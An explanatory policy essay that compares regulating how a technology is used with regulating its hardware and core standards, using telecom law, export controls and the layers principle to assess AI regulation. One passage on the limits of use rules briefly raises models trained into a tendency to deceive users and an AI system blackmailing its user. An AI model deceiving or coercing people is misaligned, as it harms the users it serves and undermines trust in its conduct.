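# Regulating uses of a technology versus regulating its hardware and core standards

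## What does it mean to regulate a use rather than a technology?

Governments can regulate how people use a technology or regulate the technology itself. Fraud laws, for example, regulate use, and they apply whether the fraudster writes letters or emails. Rules about the technology itself can cover how manufacturers build it, which technical standards it follows, and who may buy its key parts. One of the main disputes in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is now which approach should come first.

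One side of the dispute argues from history. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Matt Perault (2025) says that the law has traditionally dealt with technology according to "how it's used, not how it's made". Perault points out that no general statute governs how companies build computers, while a person who commits a crime with a computer is held responsible for the crime, and argues that AI law should follow the same pattern. The recommendation draws much of its appeal from the historical claim, which readers can check.

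Perault wrote as US state legislatures were opening sessions in which some lawmakers wanted to classify AI models by the mathematics behind them and attach duties to developing some of them. California now has a law whose main provisions apply to "frontier developers", roughly the companies that train the most capable models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, restricted sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. On Perault's account of the history, such measures break with long practice. If governments have regularly regulated hardware and standards, the case against these measures needs other grounds.

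### Layers

Much of the argument concerns which *layer* of a technology a rule applies to. A layer is one level of a system in which each level relies on the one below. The internet is the standard example. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* (2026) follows a text message from a laptop to a server. The user types the message into a messaging program, which belongs to the application layer. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) breaks the message into segments and checks that they all arrive, in order. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts each segment into a packet with the sender's and recipient's addresses and routes it across the networks in between. Another protocol, such as Wi-Fi or Ethernet, wraps the packet in a frame for the next stretch of the journey. The physical layer, at the bottom, carries the frame as a string of ones and zeros, by radio to the router and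 then along fibre-optic cable. The server then reverses these steps.

Lawyers often add a content layer on top, for the words and images that people exchange. *The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) does so, and argues that law should tackle a problem at the layer where it arises. For most policy purposes, four layers are enough: the physical network, the protocols, the applications and the content.

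This structure has billions of websites at the top and many kinds of cable and radio link at the bottom, but it is narrow in the middle, where most applications depend on the same few protocols, above all TCP and IP. These protocols are *core standards*, meaning shared technical specifications on which many products depend. Mobile phone standards are another example. A rule that changed TCP/IP would affect nearly everything people do online, far more than a rule about one website would.

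AI has comparable parts. Specialised chips sit in data centres, many of which rent out their computing power over the internet. Developers use it to train models, and they and other companies build applications such as chatbots, coding tools and hiring software on top of the models. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) sorts these parts into infrastructure, logical and social layers, like those of the internet. It places California's law in the logical layer, with the models, and the European Union's rules on high-risk AI applications mainly in the social layer, with the people and institutions that use AI.

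The parallel is weakest at the middle level, because TCP/IP is an open specification that anyone may build on, while a few companies own most of the leading AI models. Sabbah and Uziel do find shared components at this level too, such as PyTorch, a free software framework for machine learning. But a duty on a model developer applies to one firm and its product, so the regulation of telephone equipment or computers may be a better precedent than the history of internet protocols.

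Regulating the application layer is different from regulating use, though Perault comes close to equating them by describing past law as regulation of browsers and websites and not of the protocols underneath. A law that required browser makers to build in an age check would apply at the application layer but govern the design of a product. A measure at the bottom layer can also target one group's conduct. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Bureau of Prisons can get special temporary permission to jam radio signals to stop particular people in particular places from using mobile phones.

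### Triggers and duties

A *use rule* applies to what someone does with a technology, whatever the technology is made of. A *technology rule* applies to making, designing, selling or transferring a technology, before anyone has used it for a particular purpose. For example, a ban on stalking people with tracking tags is a use rule, while a requirement that every tag beep when it travels with a stranger would be a technology rule.

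Many rules combine regulation of a technology with regulation of its use, so it helps to distinguish a rule's *trigger* (the fact that makes it apply) from its *duty* (what it then requires or forbids). One can concern the technology while the other concerns its use.

The chip rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is a good example of regulating a use. It is an *export control*, a rule requiring a government licence before an item, software or technical information goes to certain countries or persons. It covers advanced chips, which BIS identifies largely by their performance, but the new data-centre provision requires a licence only when the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters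 or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power, counted across data centres that work as one. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Under this provision, whether the same chip in the same building needs a licence can depend on who rents it and what for.

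BIS calls this an *end-use control*, meaning an export control that applies only when the item is bound for a listed purpose or kind of user. On the definitions above, this is mostly not a use rule, because the duty falls on a seller at the moment of transfer, before anyone has run anything on the chips. It comes closer to one when a data centre that bought its chips lawfully later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that the data centre must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. An earlier BIS regulation, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, works similarly. It lists classes of chips and computers and requires a licence when the exporter knows that they are for a supercomputer in one of the listed countries.

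Conversely, a rule triggered by a use can require changes to the technology itself. If a rule requires hiring software to give fair results, for example, a developer may have to change the model's training data to comply. Sabbah and Uziel point out this effect for fairness rules generally.

Technology rules take several forms:

| Form | Usual trigger | Duty | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A maker wants to put a product on the market | Satisfy a regulator first | A new medicine |
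| Design mandate | A company sells a product or runs a network of a given type | Build in a technical capability, or leave it out | A tracking tag that must beep |
| Government choice of a standard | A supplier wants to enter a market or use a radio band | Follow the chosen specification | One mobile phone standard for a whole region |
| Denial of supply | A seller has a buyer in a listed country or of a listed kind | Get a licence or refuse the sale | Advanced chips for Chinese companies |
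| Duties on makers above a threshold | A developer's *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, passes a set figure | Publish, test or report, depending on the law | A safety plan for a very large AI model |

These measures differ greatly in how burdensome they are. Denying supply can keep a buyer from getting a product at all, while a duty that applies above a threshold may only require publishing a document. Someone who objects to "regulating the technology" may have good reasons to oppose one of these measures but not another.

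### One example: secret listening to telephone calls

The most direct way to deal with people who secretly listen to telephone calls is to punish them. Section 2511 of the federal criminal code, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), applies to anyone who intentionally intercepts a call, or who discloses or uses information they know came from an illegal interception. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine or both. The law interferes with rather little lawful activity, because its exceptions depend on the circumstances of the act. A person may record their own call, or a call that one participant has agreed to let them record, unless the purpose is criminal or wrongful. Police may listen with a court order, and switchboard operators may overhear what their job makes unavoidable.

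This is close to a pure use rule, though a few of its exceptions depend on engineering. For example, people who share certain radio frequencies may listen to one another's traffic if it is not scrambled or encrypted. The rule's weakness is that it takes effect only after someone has listened, and the victim of a competent eavesdropper has nothing to report.

Congress went further in the same 1968 act and banned the equipment. The U.S. Code's Section 2512, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting devices prohibited*, forbids anyone to make, possess, sell, ship or advertise a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. The ban applies even if nobody has used the device to listen to anything. The maximum prison term is again five years. Telephone companies,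 government bodies and their contractors are exempt in the normal course of their work.

The ban covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for eavesdropping, whatever their owners intend. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists examples from congressional records, including a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers and cigarette packs. Directional microphones of the kind that broadcasters point at sports fields stay legal. In *United States v. Schweihs*, the court held that even a device bought specifically for eavesdropping falls outside the ban if its design does not make it primarily useful for that purpose, and the judges in *United States v. Herring* later quoted the passage.

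Even so, the ban covers some conduct that section 2511 allows. Federal law generally lets people secretly record their own conversations, but they may not own a microphone disguised as a fountain pen for that purpose. The restriction on advertising is broader, and the Department of Justice notes that an advertisement promoting secret recording is illegal even when the device is ordinary and the recording would be lawful.

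The 1968 act counts against the strict form of the historical claim, since for more than half a century US law has regulated both this use and the tools for it. The act is weaker evidence about AI, because Section 2512 covers objects with hardly any other purpose and deliberately excludes general audio equipment. A fast chip or a trained model has many lawful uses, so the section is not a precedent for controlling either one.

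The companies that carry the calls can have duties as well. Under section 2511 a company that offers an electronic communication service to the public may not intentionally divulge the contents of a message in transit to anyone but the intended recipient, with exceptions for consent, for forwarding and for some evidence of crime. Telephone companies may not monitor calls at random except to check the equipment or the quality of the service. These duties last for as long as the company offers the service, and they rule out some monitoring that might be quite innocent, such as sampling calls to learn what customers talk about. They are still use rules, because they govern what the company does and not what its network is made of. (US law also obliges carriers to keep their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps, and that is a design mandate.)

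A government could instead require protection in the telephone standard itself, for instance by making every phone encrypt its calls, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can understand them. Such a rule would bind every manufacturer and network operator before anyone made a call, and it would work even against eavesdroppers the police would never have found. It would also affect every lawful call, and all customers would pay for it, including those nobody wants to overhear. How much it hindered the police would depend on where the encryption stopped. The carrier could still provide the call under a court order if encryption covered only the radio link between handset and mast, but would have only scrambled audio to provide if it ran from one handset to the other.

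Lastly, anyone who wants to export interception equipment from the United States needs a licence for every destination, including close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Communications intercepting devices; software and technology for communications intercepting devices*. The rule again covers devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secret listening, "even though they may also have innocent uses". The Bureau's *Imposition of Foreign Policy Controls on Surreptitious Communications Intercepting Devices* imposed new controls on the devices and on related software and technology in 2006. The Bureau generally grants licences to communications companies, to US federal, state and local government bodies, and to people under contract with either, and generally refuses everyone else. A US manufacturer without such a contract could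 therefore expect a refusal if it tried to sell a hidden microphone to a foreign police force, even for listening that a court in that country had approved.

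## Why do some argue that law should govern uses, and when does the argument fail?

The main argument for regulating uses is that a rule about cables, chips or internet protocols affects everyone who relies on them, and nearly all of those people are doing nothing wrong. Few technologies have as narrow a purpose as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive, which is made for eavesdropping. Legal scholars have developed this argument in most detail for the internet.

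### The layers principle

Solum and Chung divide the internet into six layers, from top to bottom: content, application, transport (TCP), internet protocol (IP), link (the connection between a computer and the physical network), and physical. Their *layers principle* is that regulators should respect the integrity of this structure. It has two corollaries.

The first, *layer separation*, is that no rule should make one layer handle data differently because of information available only at another. For example, a government that wanted to stop people sharing copied music could assign each internet program a number in a registry, require every packet to carry the number of the program that sent it, and order network operators to drop packets from file-sharing programs. The operators' equipment would then have to sort traffic by application, which the internet's design does not require it to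 do.

The second corollary, *minimising layer crossing*, applies when a government has a compelling reason to cross layers. It should then choose the workable rule that acts closest to the layer it wants to affect. Solum and Chung measure the distance by numbering the layers from one to six and subtracting. A rule about applications meant to change content has a distance of one, while a rule about cables with the same aim has a distance of five, the largest possible.

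The main argument against layer-crossing rules is that they block innocent uses and miss some harmful ones. The lower layers carry data without examining what it means, so a rule applied there can't separate harmful uses from innocent ones. If a country cuts its cables to keep out pornography, it also loses access to baseball scores and scholarly papers, and some pornography still gets in because people can connect by satellite or through the international telephone system.

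A case from 1999 illustrates both faults. During NATO's war against Serbia, an internet provider in Belgrade warned that its American satellite company was about to cut its link because of a US trade embargo. The Clinton administration decided to leave the link up and encouraged Serbians to use it. Cutting the link would have isolated the Serbian government's opponents, who were common among the country's internet users. It also would not have stopped traffic from travelling by other routes unless all of Serbia's neighbours had cooperated.

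Solum and Chung also base their argument on innovation. Because the lower layers treat all data alike, anyone can build a new application without asking network operators for permission. If the network had sorted traffic by application, the World Wide Web would have cost Tim Berners-Lee much more to develop and might never have appeared. Nobody can estimate such losses in advance because the inventions do not exist yet. One exception to equal treatment may do little damage because programmers can work around it, but the work grows quickly as exceptions accumulate.

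For this reason, Solum and Chung reject the usual method of weighing each rule on its own merits. They propose a strong presumption against crossing layers, which a government can overcome if it shows a compelling interest and has considered the alternatives. Disrupting an enemy's communications in wartime might qualify.

The layers principle is narrower than a general preference for use rules, since it allows a rule about cables if the problem is in the cables. Applied to AI, it would count against restricting chips to stop people committing fraud with chatbots, but not against a rule on model training if the danger came from the training.

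The argument about fit also applies unevenly to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read users' requests and the model's answers, so it has a better chance than a cable operator of telling harmful uses from lawful ones. A chip maker usually cannot see these exchanges after selling the chip, and neither can a developer that has published its *model weights*, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working model.

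Critics have accepted that layering is good engineering but doubted how much law can rest on it. The computer scientist Edward Felten did so in *Layers* (2003), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was responding to Solum and Chung, who had presented the *end-to-end principle* as a consequence of layering. This principle holds that most of a network's intelligence should sit in the computers at its edges and little in its core. Felten argued that it follows only from the kind of layering the internet's designers chose, and that they could have built deep layers into the core as well. Solum and Chung accepted this from an engineer's perspective, but answered that their claim concerned the internet's existing protocols and that anyone redesigning those protocols would need both principles.

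Felten's other objection, which matters more to a legislator, is that network address translation breaks both principles yet is widespread and useful. It lets many devices share one internet address. A ban on it would satisfy layering and end-to-end design but conflict with how the internet actually works. Felten still thought regulatory plans that conflicted with either principle were usually unwise, but he treated the principles as rules of thumb that could not replace detailed knowledge of the network.

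The law professor Christopher Yoo warns in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013) that writing layers into law could lock in the internet's present architecture. Layering makes it easy to improve one layer without changing the others, but it impedes inventions that need several layers to change together. A law that strictly enforced layering would also hinder useful products that already violate it, such as firewalls inside a network, which read information that belongs to the transport layer, and spam filters, which often read the email itself.

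Yoo's warning applies most strongly to proposals for compulsory open interfaces between layers. Solum and Chung themselves thought it would be a terrible idea to let people sue over violations of the layers principle, and they thought engineers might one day find a better architecture. But legislators could make the same mistake with AI by treating the single model as a fixed layer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that their capabilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A law focused on the single model could therefore miss much of the risk.

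### Technology-neutral law

European telecommunications law has a related principle, *technology neutrality*. *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* quotes the European Union's 2002 definition, under which a neutral rule neither imposes nor favours a particular type of technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) explain the principle's economic purpose, which is that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. They add that a policy's neutrality depends on its economic effects, so it cannot be judged from the wording alone.

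Neutral laws can also last longer. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, a US health-privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) argues that AI differs only in degree from earlier automated systems. The US tax authority first used computers to choose returns for audit in 1962, and the algorithmic FICO credit score dates from 1989. If the article is right, much of the experience of overseeing these systems should carry over to AI.

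A rule that names a technical property can go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding.

Technology neutrality differs from regulating use, though people often confuse the two. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, both find several meanings in the term. A law requiring every mobile network to support wiretaps, whatever its radio standard, would be technology-neutral but would still regulate the technology rather than its use. *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013) argues that neutral law sometimes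 needs technology-specific rules to support it, for instance where a design threatens the substance of a human right. A general right to privacy may give little protection to people whose devices record them by default.

### The case for regulating uses of AI

Perault's historical examples come mainly from the internet. Perault says lawmakers put no regulatory burdens on TCP/IP, HTTP (the protocol for websites), or SMTP (the protocol for email), so developers could build freely with them. Perault's other example is a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts a person with a hammer, but lawmakers have not created a separate regime for making them.

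Supporters of regulating uses argue that a complicated law on model development would hurt competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to it and a start-up cannot. Such a law would also leave a fraudster's liability unchanged, because fraud is illegal with or without AI. Perault would prefer governments to enforce existing law better by training prosecutors in the technology and helping agencies share information.

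Perault's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups and would gain if legislators accepted this advice. That is a good reason to check the evidence, but compliance costs can still burden small companies more than large ones.

The examples suggest only that the internet grew quickly while Congress left three protocols alone. Telephone equipment and exports of fast computers have a different history. The hammer is also an unusually easy case, because it can injure only one person at a time and the person swinging it has to be close by. US federal law has restricted machine guns themselves since 1934, even though murder was already a crime.

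The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, would regulate applications of AI in high-risk fields such as health care and criminal justice. He compares AI models with web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose developers cannot ensure that nobody will misuse them. Howard argues that if the law made the creators of such tools liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could create them.

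A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to certifying AI systems before release, because no test can cover every tool and setting that a system will later encounter, including tools that do not yet exist. The commentary favours continuous evaluation in real use, and it compares AI with driving and medicine, where the law regulates the activity. However, those comparisons also support checks before release, since drivers and doctors need a licence before they start, and a new car has to meet safety standards before anyone drives it.

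*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article of February 2026, favours acting at service points such as app stores and cloud providers. This makes use rules more practical, because a government can supervise a few large intermediaries more easily than millions of users. But it also moves some way towards regulating technology. A cloud provider that closes a proven fraudster's account is helping to enforce a use rule, whereas a rule that makes an app store reject a product before anyone has misused it regulates supply. Neither kind of intermediary can do much about an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and run, once someone has installed it on their own computer.

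### When use rules fall short

Use rules depend on deterrence, so the authorities must be able to find violators and impose a penalty that matters. Suppose a fraudster gains $1,000 from each fraud and has a 1% chance of conviction. The fine must exceed $100,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average, and many fraudsters could not pay that much. Prison can make up some of the difference, but only for people the police can identify and the courts can reach, which excludes many anonymous users and many who live abroad. If thousands of people each do a little harm, prosecuting them may cost more than the harm. And no individual could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

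In these cases it may make sense to give someone else a duty. The *least-cost avoider* is whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists finding that party among its considerations for policymakers. It also considers rules for chip designers, cloud companies, data suppliers and model developers. The best candidate depends on the harm. For payment fraud, it may be the bank, which can delay a suspicious transfer. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it may be the developer or a company that sells synthetic DNA.

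Some dangers do not come from a user's choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, and that its users will generally be unable to detect or deal with it. If an AI system blackmailed its user, that user would be the victim, and a rule about how people use AI would not help. Such a rule also would not help with harm that occurs inside the developer's company before anyone outside has used the model.

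Legislators also have to know which uses to regulate. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. He was speaking of the more extreme risks in particular. The European Union's AI Act began as a law about particular uses and gained separate duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

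Harris's objection is weaker against general laws. A fraud statute covers methods its drafters did not foresee, because it defines the offence by the deception and the loss. The objection applies mainly to laws that list high-risk uses and attach special duties to each.

Such laws can be burdensome too. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have covered developers, distributors and business users of AI, apart from small businesses. Those covered would have had to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, since the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

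HB 1709 is good evidence that a use-based law can cost more than a law for a handful of developers. But most of the bill's cost would have come from paperwork that lawful users had to complete in advance, so it is weak evidence against Perault's proposal that governments punish harmful conduct under existing law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize rules triggered by a model's properties, and would instead place duties on the largest developers as companies.

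### Physical and non-physical things

The effectiveness of a technology rule depends partly on whether there is a physical object to control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies that people have proposed as models for AI policy. The table gives Vermeer's assessment of each and the main results.

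| Technology | Security or safety risk | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states have acquired weapons; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| The internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | Governments paid for early research, and private bodies took over the standards |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Export controls probably slowed its spread, but determined users still got it |
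| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Scientists observed a pause on some experiments in the 1970s; in 2018 a researcher edited human embryos in breach of Chinese rules |

Vermeer concludes that non-physical assets, such as knowledge and software, are far harder to govern than physical ones. Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret, for example, but a leaked design cannot be made secret again, and a determined state can repeat the research without stealing anything. Efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore focused on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can monitor. Encryption gave inspectors nothing comparable to monitor, because people could copy an algorithm at almost no cost.

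The comparison is limited evidence because it covers only four cases, which Vermeer chose mainly because influential people were already citing them. Physical assets also cannot explain the whole pattern. Nuclear weapons were also expensive, and governments agreed on how dangerous they were. The embryo editing of 2018 involved patients and a laboratory, but existing rules failed to prevent it. Vermeer attributes much of the difference between the genetic cases to consensus, since a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks in the 1970s, while embryo editing raised ethical questions that divided a larger group.

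For AI, the finding applies differently to chips, which are physical, and model weights, which are files, though people often discuss rules for the two together. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or weights. He sees nuclear policy as a possible guide if AI proves very dangerous, takes large resources to build and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. If the risks prove minimal, he
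considers the internet a better guide. If AI is dangerous but takes few resources to develop, he looks to genetic engineering and warns against copying the controls on encryption. Different parts of AI may fit different descriptions, since training a leading model takes a great many chips and running a small downloaded one takes very few.

### An illustration of the costs

A simple model with invented figures shows when a technology rule is worth its cost to lawful users. Let *p* be the share of uses that are harmful, *h* the harm that each one does, and *v* the value of each lawful use. A technology rule prevents a share *d* of harmful uses beyond what a use rule would prevent, but it also stops a share *b* of lawful use. Assume for now that the use rule costs lawful users nothing. The technology rule is then better when

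p·h·d > (1 − p)·v·b

The left side is the extra harm the rule prevents per use of the technology, and the right side is the lawful value it destroys. Suppose that one use in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a lawful use is worth $10 (v = 10), and the rule stops 5% of lawful use (b = 0.05) and an extra 30% of harmful use (d = 0.3). Out of a million uses, the rule prevents an extra 300 harmful ones and 49,950 lawful ones worth $499,500. The harm prevented exceeds the value lost only if each harmful use causes more than $1,665 of damage.

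The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Harm per harmful use must exceed |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1,665 |
| Ten times as many uses are harmful (p = 0.01) | $165 |
| The rule stops a tenth as much lawful use (b = 0.005) | about $167 |
| The rule prevents a tenth as many extra harmful uses (d = 0.03) | $16,650 |
| Nine in ten uses are harmful (p = 0.9) | about $0.19 |

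The last row resembles a ban on devices primarily useful for eavesdropping. Such devices have so few lawful uses that preventing even a small harm justifies the rule. General-purpose technologies are closer to the first row, where the rule makes sense only if each misuse is serious or the rule leaves nearly all lawful users unaffected.

A use rule can also burden lawful users, as HB 1709 would have done. If the use rule stops 4% of lawful use and the technology rule would replace it, the technology rule stops only one percentage point more, and the threshold falls from $1,665 to $333.

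The model treats all harmful uses as equally easy to prevent, which probably makes technology rules look more effective than they are. Determined users obtained strong encryption despite export controls, and they may well have been the people who worried the authorities most. A rule that mainly stops careless amateurs can prevent 30% of harmful uses but much less than 30% of the harm. The model also leaves out the cost of enforcement and, because it covers only uses of a finished product, the dangers that arise in training.

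The figure for *v* also omits lost innovation, because it covers only the uses that people already have. Solum and Chung's argument about the Web concerns uses that nobody has thought of yet. Including these would increase the loss from a technology rule by an amount that no one can calculate beforehand.

The argument for regulating uses is weaker when harm could be irreversible. An average value of *h* does not distinguish a thousand small frauds from one disaster with the same total loss. But a government can tighten the law after the first few frauds, whereas a single release of a dangerous pathogen may leave it no chance to correct the mistake. Because of that risk, a legislator could reasonably accept a technology rule that fails the test on average figures.

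## How far do telecommunications rules reach into equipment and standards?

For decades, regulators have decided what telephone and broadcasting equipment people may connect, sell or import. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934. Some of its equipment rules opened the telephone network to other companies' products, while others limited what manufacturers could build. Both kinds are technology rules, though critics of technology rules usually have the second kind in mind.

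### Opening the telephone network

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) supplied most of the US telephone system, including the telephones in customers' homes. The tariffs it filed with the FCC, which set out its charges and conditions, forbade customers from attaching anything the company had not provided.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. It had been on sale since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. In 1948 its maker complained to the FCC that telephone companies were telling dealers and customers that the tariffs prohibited it. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later. It accepted that the cup did not physically damage the network, but found that the cup could make the speaker's voice quieter and somewhat distorted, and treated this as a harm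 to the public.

A federal appeals court set the decision aside. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, Bazelon (1956) pointed out that only the two people on the call would notice the change. The telephone companies did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which might distort the voice even more. The judge wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

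The next dispute concerned the Carterfone, a device that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. An operator at a radio base station placed the telephone handset in a cradle so the caller could talk to someone in the field. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones to dealers and distributors between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned their customers not to use them.

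AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the whole system unless it controlled every part. It also expected other manufacturers to resist improvements that would make their products obsolete. Writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Commissioner Johnson (1968) rejected both arguments, finding that AT&T had not shown that harmless devices threatened the system and that owners of devices outdated by network improvements would have to rebuild them or stop using them. The FCC struck down the tariff because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, but it let telephone companies propose reasonable technical standards.

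AT&T used that permission to write new tariffs that allowed other companies' equipment only through a connecting device that AT&T supplied. The FCC recorded in 1969 that the tariffs also reserved to the telephone company any device that sent dialling signals, such as an ordinary telephone. The right to attach harmless equipment therefore had little value while AT&T could decide what was harmless. According to the website History of Computer Communications, state regulators then investigated the harm that customers' equipment might do, partly with data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision.

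The FCC settled the matter in the 1970s with a registration programme, which became Part 68 of its rules. The current version, *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists four kinds of harm: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, malfunctions in its billing equipment, and worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call. That exception is essentially Bazelon's reasoning about the Hush-A-Phone. Customers may connect approved equipment. If a device causes harm, or is about to, the telephone company may temporarily suspend service, but it must tell the customer how to complain to the FCC and allow them a chance to fix the problem.

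In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC privatised the approval of terminal equipment, so approval no longer comes from the government. The agency relied on technical criteria set by industry and remained the last resort for disputes.

Part 68 regulates the technology itself, since equipment needs approval before anyone makes a call with it. Yet it let people buy modems, fax machines and answering machines from many manufacturers and connect them to the telephone network. Repealing the FCC's authority over equipment would not have had the same effect, because AT&T's own restrictions would have remained. A few duties in Part 68 do constrain manufacturers for other reasons. For example, most telephones have had to work with hearing aids since 1989 and to have a volume control since 2000.

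### Transmission and the services built on it

By the mid-1960s companies were renting out time on computers that customers reached by telephone line. The FCC had to decide whether these companies were in the telephone business, and so subject to controls on their prices and services. In 1966 it opened the first of three proceedings known as the *Computer Inquiries*. History of Computer Communications reports that fifty-five corporations responded, and that the FCC's staff lacked the resources and expertise to make sense of the responses. In 1968 the staff hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyze them.

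In its 1980 decision in the second inquiry, the FCC distinguished transmission from what people did with it. A *basic* service only moved a customer's information from one place to another. An *enhanced* service also processed the information, for instance by storing it, changing its format or letting the customer search a database. The FCC continued to regulate basic services as telephone service but left enhanced ones unregulated.

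That freedom depended on duties imposed on the companies that owned the wires. AT&T had to run its enhanced services through a separate subsidiary and sell transmission to rival providers on the same terms it gave that subsidiary. From 1983 the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local networks. When internet providers appeared, they could therefore rent ordinary business lines, and many of their customers could stay online for the price of a local call.

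Perault can fairly cite the Computer Inquiries as a case of regulators leaving a new industry alone. The policy is also close to what Solum and Chung later recommended, because it dealt with a monopoly over wires by regulating the wires. But online services in 1985 also depended on federal rules that required telephone companies to sell them lines and allowed customers to attach modems.

### Radio emissions and television sets

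Ordinary computers have had to meet federal limits on radio emissions for more than four decades. A computer's circuits give off radio energy that can disturb a nearby television or radio. The Communications Act allows the FCC to regulate devices that may cause such interference, and the FCC extended its limits to computers in 1979, when home machines were beginning to sell.

Part 15 of the FCC's rules limits radio emissions from nearly any product whose digital circuits use timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second, which includes every modern computer. At frequencies between 30 and 88 megahertz, a computer for home use may produce a field of at most 100 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away. The limit is looser for a server sold to a data centre. Manufacturers must show compliance before they sell the product. They can issue a declaration themselves for a computer without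 a radio transmitter, but a product that transmits on purpose, such as a laptop with Wi-Fi, needs a certificate from a body that the FCC recognises.

Perault's statement that no general statute governs how companies build computers is therefore true only in a limited sense. Federal law regulates computer hardware before sale, though it does not restrict what a computer may calculate or who may own one. Part 15 is a modest precedent for AI because it deals with a physical side effect that engineers can measure in a laboratory, and nearly every product can pass once its maker adds some shielding.

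Television law went further by requiring sets to have a particular capability. In the early 1960s most sets could receive only VHF channels, so stations on the newer UHF channels had few viewers, and manufacturers had little reason to add UHF tuners. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 let the FCC require sets that could "adequately" receive every frequency it had allocated to television, which meant that even buyers who never watched UHF had to pay for the tuner.

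Congress kept this power narrow. The original bill would have let the FCC set minimum performance standards for all television receivers, but legislators removed that wording after criticism. When the FCC later tried to require better UHF reception than existing technology could provide, a court overturned the requirement. Within those limits, the act remained useful because it referred to frequencies rather than to a type of tuner. Four decades after it passed, the FCC used it to require digital tuners, and the courts upheld the requirement.

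The FCC had less success with the *broadcast flag*, a code in a digital television signal that marked a programme as protected. Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would spread high-quality copies over the internet. In 2003 the FCC ordered that all new devices that could receive digital broadcasts, including computers with tuners, recognise the flag and prevent redistribution. The order would have applied to devices made from July 2005.

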